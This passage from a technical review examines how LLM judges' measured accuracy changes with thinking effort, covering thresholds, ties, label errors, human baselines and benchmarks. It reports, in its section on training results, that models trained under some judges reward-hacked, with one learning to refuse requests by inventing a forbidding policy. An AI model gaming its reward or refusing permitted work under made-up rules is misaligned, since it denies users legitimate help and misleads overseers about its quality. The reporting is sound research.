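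Averaged across nine safety datasets, thinking raised the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model from 54.5 to 65.8 percent but lowered its AUROC from 0.801 to 0.733. The model got worse at ranking texts by risk, and its accuracy rose only because its scores suited the default threshold better. For a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy rose from 79.4 to 81.9 percent while AUROC barely changed (0.885 and 0.886). Choosing a better threshold could probably have produced much of either gain with the model's thinking turned off.

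The effect of thinking can also differ along the curve. Chegini and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to detect unsafe text and set the threshold so that it flagged at most 1 percent of safe texts. The model caught 40.0 percent of unsafe texts without thinking but only 13.8 percent with it. Thinking had pushed its probabilities toward 0 or 1, so its false alarms were about as confident as its correct warnings. In one example, the probability another Llama model gave that a harmless prompt was unsafe rose from 9 to 99 percent as it deliberated. A monitor that must rarely raise false alarms could therefore catch fewer unsafe texts with thinking even while its accuracy improved.

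Precision also depends on how common flawed answers are. If 1 percent of answers were flawed, a judge that failed 84 percent of the flawed answers and 16 percent of the sound ones would have a precision of about 5 percent. An experimenter comparing precision across compute budgets therefore needs to use the same mix of flawed and sound answers at each budget.

Some judges return only a verdict, which gives one point instead of a curve. *OSReward* (2026) tests judges of agents that operate computers, and plots recall on successful attempts against recall on failed ones. This at least shows whether a judge tends to accept failures or reject successes. Most of the judges were lenient, accepting nearly every attempt, including failures.

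More thinking doesn't always change a judge's leniency. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* measures leniency as the share of a judge's errors that come from passing an answer that should fail. Giving judges a more detailed prompt cut this share from 81.3 to 52.4 percent with little effect on accuracy. Switching from medium to low effort changed it by an average of 2.3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. These judges were given the correct answer, which may have left little for extra thinking to change.

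### Ties, order and unreadable verdicts

Pairwise accuracy seems simple, but the experimenter has to decide what to do when the judge calls a tie. Landesberg compared two ways of using GPT-5 on the same 7,000 pairs. In one, it scored each response separately, and the two scores were equal for 59.8 percent of pairs. In the other, it compared the responses directly and called a tie for only 3.9 percent. The first two rows below are Landesberg's results, and the third follows approximately from the tie rates:

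| How a tie counts | Separate scores | Direct comparison | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 75.2% | 81.1% | 5.9 points |
| Half right | 60.5% | 80.6% | 20.1 points |
| Wrong | about 30% | about 78% | about 48 points |

The same problem arises on a scaling curve if the judge calls fewer ties as it thinks longer. Leaving ties out would hide most of the change, while counting them as errors would exaggerate it. Forbidding ties avoids having to choose how to score them, but forces the judge to guess when it sees no difference.

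Judges can also change their verdict when the two responses swap places. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that Qwen3-1.7B did so on 32.0 percent of pairs in LLMBar, a benchmark of how well judges assess instruction following. Several MiniMax models did so on 11.7 to 14.7 percent of pairs.

Some studies present each pair in both orders and count the judge as right only if it prefers the better response both times. When ties aren't allowed, a judge that changes its verdict is right in exactly one order. If a is its average accuracy over the two orders and f is the share of pairs on which it changes its verdict, then

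accuracy with both orders required = a − f/2

Suppose more thinking cuts f from 32 to 14 percent while average accuracy stays at 75 percent. Accuracy under the stricter rule then rises from 59 to 68 percent, because the judge is more consistent, though no more accurate on average. The stricter rule also lowers the score for guessing. A judge that tosses a coin each time gets 25 percent, and one that always picks the first response gets zero.

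How the experimenter handles unreadable verdicts matters most at low thinking caps, where judges are more likely to run out of tokens before they answer. Suppose a judge gives no readable verdict in 40 percent of its outputs at a low cap and in 1 percent at a high cap, and its readable verdicts are right 80 percent of the time at both. If the experimenter leaves out the unreadable outputs, the curve is flat at 80 percent. If they are replaced with coin tosses, it rises from 68 to about 80 percent, and if they are counted as errors, it rises from 48 to 79 percent.

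Leaving out unreadable outputs biases the score, because the items on which a cap interrupts the judge are often the hardest. The low-cap score would then cover mostly easy items, and the curve could fall as the cap rises and the hard items return. Counting unreadable outputs as "fail" is also misleading, because at a very low cap the judge would seem to fail everything, which gave 80 percent accuracy in the earlier example.

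Some judges produce unreadable outputs even when they have enough tokens. After the first stage of training, Liu and colleagues' reasoning judges did this 5 to 10 percent of the time, for example by repeating themselves endlessly. A second stage cut the rate to below 1 percent, and the team attributes most of the improvement from that stage to better formatting. Experimenters should report the share of unreadable verdicts at every budget, so that readers can tell how much of a rise in accuracy comes from the judge giving readable verdicts more often.

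### Why best-of-N depends on more than the judge

Best-of-N selection measures how much a judge improves final answers, which is something people want from a judge. But the result also depends on the generator (the model that writes the candidates) and on the number of candidates, N. If each candidate is independently correct with probability p, a perfect judge finds a correct one with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

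Suppose an imperfect judge passes 90 percent of correct answers and 20 percent of wrong ones, then picks at random among those it passed, or among all candidates if it passed none. The table shows how often it picks a correct answer from a strong generator (p = 50 percent) and a weak one (p = 5 percent):

| Candidates | Strong generator, this judge | Strong generator, perfect judge | Weak generator, this judge | Weak generator, perfect judge |
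|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 79% | 94% | 13% | 19% |
| 8 | 82% | 99.6% | 17% | 34% |
| 64 | 82% | 100% | 19% | 96% |

The judge discriminates equally well in every row, but it does far worse with the weak generator because most of the answers it passes are wrong.

Landesberg adjusts for the generator by calculating what share of the possible improvement a judge achieves:

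recovery = (judge's choice − random choice) / (best possible choice − random choice)

Each term is the average quality of the chosen answers. Recovery was only 21.0 percent when GPT-5 used its scores to choose among four responses. Recovery makes generators easier to compare, but it still depends on N, the number of candidates. In the example with the weak generator, it falls from 42 percent with eight candidates to 16 percent with 64.

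Real generators also differ in how convincing their mistakes are. *Variation in Verification* (2025) tested two Qwen3 reasoning models as judges. With stronger generators, they kept accepting correct answers but caught fewer wrong ones. So a judge's error rates with one generator may not hold with another.

More candidates can even make the chosen answer worse, as they did with the RLHFlow evaluator in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (Halder and Pehlevan, 2026) analyzes a simplified mathematical model in which a judge scores each candidate and higher-scoring candidates are more likely to win. If the judge's standard for a good answer is close enough to the correct one, error falls steadily as N grows. If it is far off, error falls only up to some N and can then rise. The paper also finds a best number of candidates in experiments with language models on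 the GSM8K problems.

To show how best-of-N results change with a judge's thinking budget, the experimenter should use the same stored candidates at every budget. The gap between the results of random and perfect selection from those candidates shows how much room the judge had to improve.

### Accurate verdicts and useful ones

A judge can do well on labeled pairs and still be a poor guide to which answer to use. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, built the JETTS benchmark to test this. They used 10 judges, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on the output of 8 generators in mathematics, programming and instruction following. The judges chose among ten complete responses, picked the most promising partial responses to guide a generator as it wrote, and wrote critiques for the generator to use in revising its response.

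For the first two tasks, Zhou and colleagues calculated

helpfulness = (judge's choice − greedy response) / (best possible choice − greedy response)

The greedy response is the one a generator writes when it always takes the most likely next token. A negative value means using the judge was worse than using the greedy response.

On RewardBench, the 70-billion-parameter version of the judge Skywork-Critic was only about 4 percent more accurate than the 8-billion-parameter version, but the gap was much larger on JETTS. There, the larger judge's helpfulness was 0.177 when choosing among complete responses and 0.132 when guiding generation, compared with 0.039 and 0.046 for the smaller one. Other small judges also came close to large ones on RewardBench but lagged on JETTS.

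Zhou and colleagues suggest that this is partly because RewardBench pairs responses from different generators, which a judge can often tell apart by style or formatting. In JETTS, the responses come from the same generator, so the judge has to rely more on their content. JETTS varied the judge's size, not its thinking time, but the choice of benchmark could affect a scaling curve in the same way. If a judge can decide most pairs in a benchmark by style, extra thinking may add little accuracy there but still help the judge choose between similar answers.

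Even the larger judges did not reliably beat a majority vote of the candidate answers in mathematics or improve on the greedy response when choosing among complete programs. No judge's critiques led to revisions that beat both the greedy response and the judge's own choice among ten responses.

### Does agreement predict training results?

Benchmark scores have not reliably predicted how well a judge works as a source of rewards in training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to give worse training results. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that its scores are a strong signal for best-of-N selection, but that high accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good training results. Scores on *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests judgments tailored to individual users, had a rank correlation of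 0.26 with results in best-of-N selection and 0.37 with results in training.

The training experiments by Liu and colleagues test the link directly for reasoning judges. The table sets each judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed set of outputs (Krippendorff's alpha times 100) beside the results of training other models under that judge:

| Judge | Agreement | Models trained under it |
|---|---|---|
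| 4 billion, reasoning, learned from gpt-oss-120b's deliberations | 85.9 | High scores from gpt-oss-120b |
| 4 billion, reasoning, learned only from rewards for its verdicts | 85.1 | Reward hacking |
| 8 billion, reasoning, learned from gpt-oss-120b's deliberations | 89.3 | High scores from gpt-oss-120b |
| 8 billion, reasoning, learned only from rewards for its verdicts | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
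| 14 billion, no reasoning, given gpt-oss-120b's grading criteria | 89.7 | Reward hacking |

The judge with the highest agreement led to reward hacking, while the first judge, almost four points lower, did not. Agreement and training results ranked the three judges trained at low, medium and high effort in the same order, so agreement is of some use as a guide. But a rise of a few points on a fixed set of outputs doesn't guarantee a better judge for training. A fixed set contains ordinary outputs from existing models, whereas training keeps shifting outputs toward whatever the judge overrates, including kinds of output that aren't in the set.

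The high scores in the table don't show that the trained models became useful, either. A Llama model trained under the first judge learned to refuse the user's request, invent a policy that forbade it, and add a note that the refusal was correct. Gpt-oss-120b rated such outputs highly. The Llama model also beat Gemini 2.5, by 89.6 percent to 85.2 percent, on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a popular chatbot benchmark, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

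## How high can a curve rise on a given benchmark?

A judge can improve while its scaling curve stays flat if the benchmark has few items on which a better judge would score higher. This may be because the judge already gets most items right, or because the reference labels on the rest are wrong or arbitrary.

### What wrong labels do to a curve

Suppose a benchmark has labels with two options, such as pass or fail, and a share e of the labels is wrong. Let a be the judge's true accuracy, and suppose that its errors have nothing to do with the errors in the labels. A verdict matches its label if both are right, which has probability a(1 − e), or if both are wrong, which has probability (1 − a)e. The total is

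measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e)

If 10 percent of the labels are wrong, a perfect judge scores 90 percent, and a judge that improves from 80 to 95 percent appears to improve from 74 to 86 percent. Wrong labels lower the ceiling and flatten the curve. If e is the fraction of labels that are wrong, the measured gain is 1 − 2e times the true gain, which is 80 percent of it here and half of it if a quarter of the labels are wrong.

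When the judge has to pick the best of four responses, it can pick a wrong response that differs from the one wrongly labeled as best. If both kinds of error are spread evenly over the three worse responses, measured accuracy is a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e/3. The same improvement then appears as a rise from 72.7 to 85.7 percent.

Label errors are rarely spread so evenly. *RankJudge* (2026) generates test conversations for judges, and its authors checked 120 pairs of them. Wrong and ambiguous labels were uncommon overall and frequent only among the hardest pairs, which are the most useful for telling strong judges apart.

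This clustering hides more of a judge's improvement than the formula predicts. Suppose 70 of 100 items are easy, with correct labels and correct verdicts at every budget. The other 30 are hard, and 10 of their labels are wrong. With more thinking, the judge goes from 10 to 25 correct verdicts on the hard items, so its true accuracy again rises from 80 to 95 percent. Applying the formula to the hard items alone (e = 1/3) gives a measured rise from 83.3 to 88.3 percent for the whole benchmark. That is only 5 of the 15 points, although the share of wrong labels is the same as before.

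If some labels are wrong, the curve can fall even as the judge improves. A label may be wrong because one response looks better than it is, and a judge that thinks briefly may make the same mistake. Suppose 10 of a benchmark's 100 labels are wrong. At a low budget, the judge gets 20 items wrong, including all 10 mislabeled ones. It matches the wrong labels on those 10 items and the correct labels on 80 others, so it scores 90%. At a higher budget, it gets only 5 items wrong, none of them mislabeled. It now disagrees with the 10 wrong labels and 5 correct ones, so it scores 85%.

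### RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench

*RewardBench* (2024) is one of three benchmarks that appear in many experiments on judges. Its response pairs come from 2,985 prompts, and their preference labels were checked by hand, according to *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*.

*RewardBench 2* uses new prompts written by people, and models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) lists 1,865 items in six subsets. Except in the subset on ties, the judge chooses among four responses, so guessing scores 25 percent instead of the 50 percent expected with two.

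Each JudgeBench item pairs a correct and an incorrect answer to a difficult question in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics or coding. The labels come from the answer keys and program tests of existing benchmarks, so they don't depend on personal preference.

The best source for current scores is *JEV-as-a-Judge*, in which Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) compared models on 1,500 pairs from RewardBench, 350 pairs from JudgeBench and a sample of 100 items from RewardBench 2. They ran most of the reasoning models at low effort. The best source for label errors is *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026).

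| Benchmark | Main sources of labels | Highest score in the comparison | Labels flagged by the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Human preferences, program tests, step labels in mathematics, rules about refusals | 94.3% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | about 4% |
| RewardBench 2 | Agreement between AI judges, automatic checks of instructions, majority answers in mathematics, deliberately off-topic responses | 79.0% (Skywork-Reward-V2, three judges tested) | about 10% |
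| JudgeBench | Answer keys and program tests, rechecked by a language model | 93.1% (GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra) | about 9% |

RewardBench leaves little room for thinking to improve accuracy. GPT-4.1, an older model that doesn't think before answering, scored 90.9 percent, 3.4 points below the best judge. Jev, the model that picks an option without writing any reasoning, scored 92.5 percent, the same as GPT-6. On JudgeBench, GPT-4.1 scored 71.7 percent and Jev 78.6 percent, so judges at that level could still gain a lot. But GPT-6 scored 93.1 percent at low effort, so its curve could rise by at most 6.9 points at higher settings, even if every label were right.

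RewardBench 2 has the most room for improvement. The highest score on the 100-item sample was 79.0 percent, but the sample is so small that the ranking of the three judges is uncertain. GPT-5.4 reached 81.5 percent on nearly the whole benchmark when Lail and Markham averaged eight of its scores. If about a tenth of the labels are wrong, roughly half of the remaining 18.5 points could be unattainable.

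### How the audit finds wrong labels

Land and Bikel collected answers from 114 models to about 21,000 items in seven benchmarks and looked for items on which better models did worse. Their method, item response theory, comes from the design of exams for people. It gives each model an ability θ and fits a curve to each item:

P(model matches the label) = c + (d − c) · σ(k(θ − b))

Here σ is the S-shaped logistic function, b is the item's difficulty and k is how sharply the item separates weak models from strong ones. The probability of a match approaches c for very weak models and d for very strong ones. On a sound item, d should be close to 1. Land and Bikel fit each item twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0, and flag the item if the second fit is better.

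The method flagged 874 items. GPT-5.4, which combined the judgments of several strong models, classified 81 percent of them as wrong or subjective, compared with 3 percent of the others. Land and Bikel inspected only the top flagged items, so most of this check relies on AI judges too. Strong models can also agree on a plausible wrong answer, and the method can't distinguish this from a wrong label.

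Many of the errors come from labeling by mechanical rules. In the RewardBench 2 subset on precise instructions, where a program checks whether a response meets a stated constraint, the audit flagged 21 percent of the items. A response can pass such a check and still be the worse answer. In one RewardBench item taken from an older chat benchmark, the answer labeled as better says that women in Japan "are expected to take the lead in business meetings".

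These shares give only a rough ceiling. The two scores of 93.1 percent on JudgeBench are higher than a perfect judge would get if all the flagged labels were wrong. Some flagged labels are probably right, the two teams used different numbers of JudgeBench items, and a judge can match a wrong label by making the same mistake.

A model may also have learned a benchmark's label errors. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, which is trained to score responses, matched 78 percent of the flagged labels on preference benchmarks, while its peers matched 38 percent. Land and Bikel couldn't inspect its training data, but they suggest that the data may have overlapped with the benchmarks or that the developers may have tuned the model to them. A high score from such a model doesn't show that other judges have room to improve.

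### What changes when a person corrects the labels

Li and colleagues took a more direct approach for two judges, Jev and GPT-6. One team member, who couldn't see the labels or verdicts, reviewed every item in a 990-item subset on which either judge had disagreed with the label.

The largest correction was on HaluEval, where judges decide whether an answer fits the evidence supplied with it. On 240 answers, Jev matched 87.5 percent of the original labels and GPT-6 matched 86.7 percent. Both judges disagreed with the original label on 26 answers, and the evidence didn't support 24 of those labels. Correcting the labels reversed the judges' order, with GPT-6 scoring 98.3 percent and Jev 95.8 percent.

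The two judges were level on RewardBench under the original labels. The reviewer sided with GPT-6 on 17 disputed items and with Jev on 5, and left 7 undecided, which gives GPT-6 a 3-point lead on the 400-item subset. On JudgeBench, the reviewer sided with GPT-6 on 57 of 69 disputed items and with Jev on one, which confirmed GPT-6's lead there.

The reviewer checked only 20 of the items on which both judges had matched the label, as controls. The reviewer would have missed any wrong labels among the rest, so the corrected scores may be somewhat too high.

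In the same data, only about a quarter of the items gave the judges much chance to differ. Li and colleagues sorted the 4,850 items from RewardBench, JudgeBench and HaluEval by how many of 13 other judges got them wrong. Jev and GPT-6 were both right on more than 99 percent of the 3,286 items that all 13 got right. Both scored 9.6 percent on the 311 items that at least 10 got wrong, many of which have questionable labels. If extra thinking raised a judge's accuracy on the remaining 1,253 items by 10 points, its overall accuracy would rise by only 2.6 points.

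### "Human agreement" is not one number

When labels come from people's opinions, experimenters often compare a judge with the agreement between human raters. But the same raters can produce very different figures. Suppose each rater independently gives the better of two verdicts 80 percent of the time, and the label is a majority vote of three raters:

| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Two raters with each other | 68.0% |
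| One rater with the majority of three others | 73.8% |
| One rater with a majority that includes that rater's own vote | 84.0% |
| A judge as accurate as one rater, with the majority of three | 73.8% |
| A judge that is right 95% of the time, with the majority of three | 85.6% |
| A perfect judge, with the majority of three | 89.6% |

The majority label is wrong 10.4 percent of the time, so the judge's figures follow from the label-error formula with e = 0.104. A judge that is exactly as good as a person scores 73.8 percent. It appears better than people when compared with the 68 percent agreement between two raters, but worse when compared with the 84 percent for raters who helped set the label. The fair comparison is with a rater whose own vote is left out of the label. If a chart shows human agreement as a horizontal line, the budget at which a judge "reaches human level" depends on which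 of these figures is used for the line.

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) tests how much this matters in software engineering. It reanalyzes judges of code summaries, commit messages (short notes that explain a change to a program) and code readability, measuring agreement with Krippendorff's alpha.

In one task, six people rated how well commit messages explained the reason for a change. On the half of the messages that the raters disputed most, GPT-4's agreement with their median rating was 0.63, while the raters' agreement with one another was 0.40. But a single rater's agreement with the median of the other five was 0.57, and GPT-4's lead of 0.06 over that figure was not statistically significant.

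Selecting disputed items can also create the illusion that a judge is better than human raters. The raters agree poorly on these items because the experimenter chose them for that disagreement, without regard to the judge's scores. To measure this effect, He and colleagues put a human rater in the judge's place on code summaries and selected the items on which the other two raters disagreed. The human "judge" beat the human baseline by 0.48 on Java code and 0.39 on Python code. GPT-4-turbo beat it by 0.26 and 0.30 on the same items, so its lead was not evidence of superhuman judgment.

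Across all items, the best judge from each original study scored below the fair human baseline on every criterion, though the difference for readability was not significant. Three newer models (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) did not consistently do better.

He and colleagues also propose a score that runs from 0 for random ratings to 1 for human agreement. For each item, let C be the average distance between two human ratings, D the average distance between the judge's rating and a human one, and R the distance expected from a scorer that ignores the item. The score is

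Σ w(R − D) / Σ w(R − C), where w is R − C, or zero if that is negative

Items on which people agree get the most weight. An item that three people rate 1, 3 and 5 on a five-point scale will often get no weight, because those ratings are no closer together than random ones.

This score allows a small test of whether extra compute helps. CodeVisionary, a method in which several AI agents write separate reports and then negotiate a rating, beat a single call to the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, on six of nine criteria. SE-Jury, which combines several judging strategies, beat the single call on four. CodeVisionary scored 1.13 on readability, but He and colleagues caution that a score above 1 means only that the judge was closer to the raters than they were to one another, not that it was better than a human judge.

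An AI judge can legitimately agree with a panel more closely than a panel member does, for example because the judge's ratings vary less at random. Such a judge predicts the panel's opinion well, but we can't tell from the panel's ratings whether it also judges quality better than a member does.

### Judges that lose to a constant

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) show how flawed a standard raters' labels can be. They tested whether cheap models that return only probabilities could replace ordinary AI judges, comparing two such models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three low-priced language models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

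The judges assessed 5,003 combinations of a text and a criterion, in nine sets ("panels") from seven benchmarks. Two panels, RiceChem (students' chemistry answers) and HealthBench (chatbot replies about health), have yes/no criteria. The other seven mostly have ratings on an ordered scale, where the label is the raters' average rounded to the nearest level.

On six of those seven panels, Rao and Callison-Burch calculated a rater reference by scoring each rater against the rounded average of the others. On two panels they also calculated a no-read baseline, which predicts the label without looking at the response. The table gives the range of accuracy for the three language models. The last two columns give quadratic-weighted kappa, which penalizes large misses most, for the three models and Jev:

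| Panel | Accuracy of language models | Rater reference | No-read baseline | Judges with one another | Judges with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELLIPSE (learners' essays) | 14.1–29.8% | 51.4% | – | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| FED-Turn (dialogue replies) | 57.7–60.6% | 63.8% | – | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| FED-Dialogue (whole dialogues) | 46.7–56.9% | 64.9% | – | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| HelpSteer2 (assistant replies) | 39.2–54.6% | – | 60.0% | 0.66 | 0.31 |
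| LFQA (long answers to questions) | 65.0–71.6% | 55.4% | 68.1% | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| USR-TC (dialogue replies) | 58.8–65.6% | 61.7% | – | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| USR-PC (dialogue replies) | 57.8–60.6% | 72.6% | – | 0.61 | 0.50 |

The HelpSteer2 baseline always predicts the most common level for each criterion. It was right 60.0 percent of the time and beat all three language models, both versions of Jev and one of the two versions of the Decider. The other version of the Decider scored 63.1 percent, but its developer had trained it on HelpSteer2 labels.

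On LFQA, the baseline uses only whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user wrote each answer. No judge was significantly more accurate than this baseline, which also beat the human reference by almost 13 points. Accuracy above the human reference therefore doesn't prove that a judge understood the answers.

These baselines had an advantage, since Rao and Callison-Burch fitted them to the same labels they predicted. They also do much worse on other measures. The HelpSteer2 constant has a kappa of zero, and on LFQA the baseline's kappa with the labels was 0.28, compared with 0.43 to 0.51 for the judges. So the judges picked up real differences between responses. A scaling curve of exact accuracy alone might not show improvements in how well judges detect these differences. Experimenters should plot the no-read baseline beside it.

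On every panel in the table, the judges agreed with one another more than with the labels. Noisy labels could produce this pattern, since several good judges would agree on the right answer where the label is wrong. Mistakes that the judges share could also produce it. Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident errors on each of the seven panels and found that the language models gave the same answer as Jev in 96.0 percent of their verdicts, compared with about 50 percent expected if their errors were independent.

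Some of these "errors" probably reflect conventions that the raters followed but the judges never saw, and more thinking is unlikely to reveal such conventions. On ELLIPSE, 99.5 percent of Jev's errors were ratings below the label. The scale describes its top level as "native-like", and trained raters who know how learners of that age write may apply that description more generously. On USR-TC, one criterion asks whether a reply makes good use of a given fact, but some items contain a placeholder instead of a fact. For one such item, all three raters said the reply had used the fact, while every judge except the Decider said it hadn't.

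How the experimenter rounds ratings matters too. Nearly half of the ELLIPSE labels are averages that fall exactly between two levels, and Rao and Callison-Burch rounded them up. One version of the Decider rated essays 0.46 levels too low on average when compared with these labels, but had almost no bias when the labels were rounded down instead.

On the paper's original question, these results favor the cheap models. Jev differed significantly from a language model in only 8 of 27 comparisons and did better in 4 of those 8, while the language models cost 29 to 325 times as much. Sending Jev's uncertain verdicts to a language model saved money but was at most 2.7 points more accurate than the best single judge, because the two kinds of judge tended to fail on the same items.

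### What high effort added

In an appendix to the same study, Rao and Callison-Burch tested extra thinking by rerunning the three language models on all nine panels at high effort. The original runs had used the providers' defaults. The default is medium effort for Luna and Gemini, and DeepSeek's token counts suggest that its default was already close to high.

| Change from default to high effort | Luna | Gemini | DeepSeek |
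|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning tokens | 1.8 times as many | 3.0 times as many | 1.2 times as many |
| Cost at fixed prices | +25% | +108% | +12% |
| Accuracy over nine panels (points) | 0.0 | +0.5 | −0.4 |
| 95% interval (points) | −0.9 to +0.8 | −0.1 to +1.2 | −1.3 to +0.6 |
| Accuracy without ELLIPSE (points) | −0.1 | −0.4 | +0.4 |

Of the 27 changes on individual panels, 12 were gains and 15 were losses. Only Gemini's 2.5-point gain on ELLIPSE remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons, and Gemini still scored far below the rater reference there. At high effort, the language models repeated 97.2 percent of Jev's most confident errors, slightly more than before.

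Many of the changed verdicts may have been due to chance. On a sample of 529 items, Luna repeated its original verdict 83.6 percent of the time in a rerun at default effort and 83.7 percent of the time at high effort, so raising its effort changed its verdicts no more than repeating the run did.

The experiment is good evidence that going from medium to high effort gains almost nothing on these panels. It can't show whether reasoning helps at all, because none of the three models ran without it. It also doesn't show that the judges had stopped improving, because the raters' unstated conventions could hide a large improvement. A judge that reads the criterion more carefully may not agree more often with raters who apply it differently. Evenly spread label errors couldn't hide a large improvement. If 20 percent of two-option labels were wrong, a true gain of 5 points would still appear as 3,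 well above all three intervals.

Testing stronger models can help check whether a benchmark limits judges' measured accuracy. Rao and Callison-Burch replaced each language model with a more expensive one from the same provider. Accuracy rose by 2.1 points for OpenAI and 3.4 for DeepSeek, but fell by 1.8 for Google. Without ELLIPSE, the OpenAI and DeepSeek gains shrank to 0.5 and 1.5 points. These results are consistent with the labels limiting how high a better judge can score, though two of the expensive models were older than the cheaper ones they replaced.

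### When the judges supply the labels

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* also found almost no difference in accuracy between low and default effort, but its benchmark left little room for one. Ten models judged 600 answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, and could see the correct answer to each question. Each model was tested with three prompts and two effort settings, which gave 60 versions of the judge.

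The labels came partly from the judges. If at least 90 percent of the judge versions gave the same verdict on an item, that verdict became the label, and people labeled the rest. All 60 versions agreed on 429 of the 600 items, so every judge scored 100 percent on those items at both effort settings, and the benchmark couldn't detect errors they all made.

On the 47 ambiguous items, where people had decided the correct verdict, changing the effort setting flipped 13.5 percent of the verdicts but moved accuracy by only 0.3 points. Only two verdicts were possible, so each flip either corrected an error or created one, and the corrections and new errors nearly canceled out. Some of the flips would probably have happened even at the same effort setting, as they did when Luna was rerun.

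On another 124 items, between 90 and 100 percent of the versions agreed. If more thinking helped one judge notice an error that nearly all the others missed, the benchmark would count its correct verdict as a mistake.

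## Why does more thinking help one judge and not another?

*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) found that one judge gained a lot from more thinking on a benchmark where another gained nothing. Faulty labels and low ceilings don't explain this difference, since they can flatten the accuracy curve of every judge on a benchmark.

### Two judges of olympiad proofs

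Grayzel used IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 attempted proofs of 30 problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Each attempt comes with a reference solution and an expert's grade from 0 to 7. The judges read the problem, the reference solution and the attempt, and gave a score of 0, 1, 6 or 7. A score of 6 or more counted as a pass, and the main measure was how often the judge and the expert agreed on pass or fail.

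Most attempts fail, so a judge that marked every attempt as a failure would still agree with the experts fairly often, scoring 0.715 on the validation sample of 200 attempts. Grayzel ran Gemini 3.1 Pro on this sample at its default setting and at high effort. The comparison of effort settings for gpt-oss-120b comes from a different 200 attempts, which Grayzel had used to explore models and settings.

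| Judge and effort | Sample | Thinking tokens | Agreement | Failing everything | Cost of 200 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, default | Validation | about 2,400 | 0.840 | 0.715 | $7.07 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | Validation | about 10,400 | 0.840 | 0.715 | $28.61 |
| gpt-oss-120b, minimal | Exploratory | – | 0.72 | 0.685 | – |
| gpt-oss-120b, highest | Exploratory | – | 0.84 | 0.685 | – |
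| gpt-oss-120b, highest | Validation | – | 0.875 | 0.715 | $0.32 |

The baseline of 0.685 follows from Grayzel's other figures. Of the 1,000 attempts, 341 pass. The validation sample contains 57 of these passes and the 600 attempts outside both samples contain 221, which leaves 63 in the exploratory sample.

Gemini changed ten of its 200 verdicts at high effort, but its agreement stayed the same, so it must have corrected five verdicts and made five others wrong. Cohen's kappa, F1 and the rank correlation with the experts' grades were each 0.01 lower at high effort.

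Gpt-oss-120b gained 12 points between minimal effort and its highest setting. The result at the highest setting replicated well, averaging 0.851 over four runs on the validation sample and reaching 0.842 on the whole benchmark. The minimal-effort result comes only from the exploratory sample, where gpt-oss-120b was only 3.5 points better than a judge that fails every item. Gemini at its default setting was already 12.5 points better than such a judge.

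Grayzel concludes that reasoning effort is "a model-specific lever", but the same model can respond differently on another task. Gpt-oss-120b was also one of the ten judges in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, where it could see the correct answers and had at most 7.3 points to gain from going beyond low effort. Checking a proof takes more work than comparing two final answers, even with a reference solution.

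Gemini still disagreed with the experts on 32 attempts in the validation sample, so it had some room to improve. However, more thinking may not settle some of these disagreements. Grayzel studied similar disagreements for a rule that passed an attempt only if three cheap judges all passed it. GPT-5.5, at its highest effort and without seeing any grades, regraded 40 of the attempts on which this rule and the expert differed. It agreed with the expert on 22 and with the rule on 18. Its explanations often depended on a convention, such as whether a proof may cite a classical theorem without proving it.

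The scoring scale adds another difficulty. A judge that would give a proof a 4 or 5 has to choose between 1 and 6, and 6 counts as a pass. Of the 45 attempts that the three judges passed and the expert failed, the expert gave 32 a 4 or 5.

### "High" is not a unit

Grayzel warns that the effort settings in the study aren't comparable across providers. The software between an experimenter and a model is one reason. Grayzel reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers. According to OpenRouter's *Reasoning Tokens*, a page of its documentation, the service translates effort settings differently for different models:

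- For models that take a token budget, it sets the budget as a share of the maximum output: 10 percent for "minimal", 20 for "low", 50 for "medium", 80 for "high" and 95 for "xhigh". A judge on "high" gets 25,600 thinking tokens if the maximum is 32,000, but only 6,400 if it is 8,000.
- For Gemini 3 models, it passes the word on to Google, which decides how many tokens to use. "Xhigh" becomes "high".
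- If a model doesn't support the requested level, it substitutes the nearest one.

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b with three reasoning effort levels: low, medium and high. Grayzel's "minimal" and "xhigh" may have run as "low" and "high". In Rao and Callison-Burch's effort runs, the software passed the requested value to OpenAI unchanged but converted it for Gemini.

Judges also differ in their default thinking settings. Docker's table of thinking controls lists the default as medium for OpenAI's models, off for Anthropic's, and left to the model for Gemini 2.5. An experiment that compares "default" with "high" would therefore measure the effect of increasing thinking for an OpenAI judge but the effect of turning it on for an Anthropic judge.

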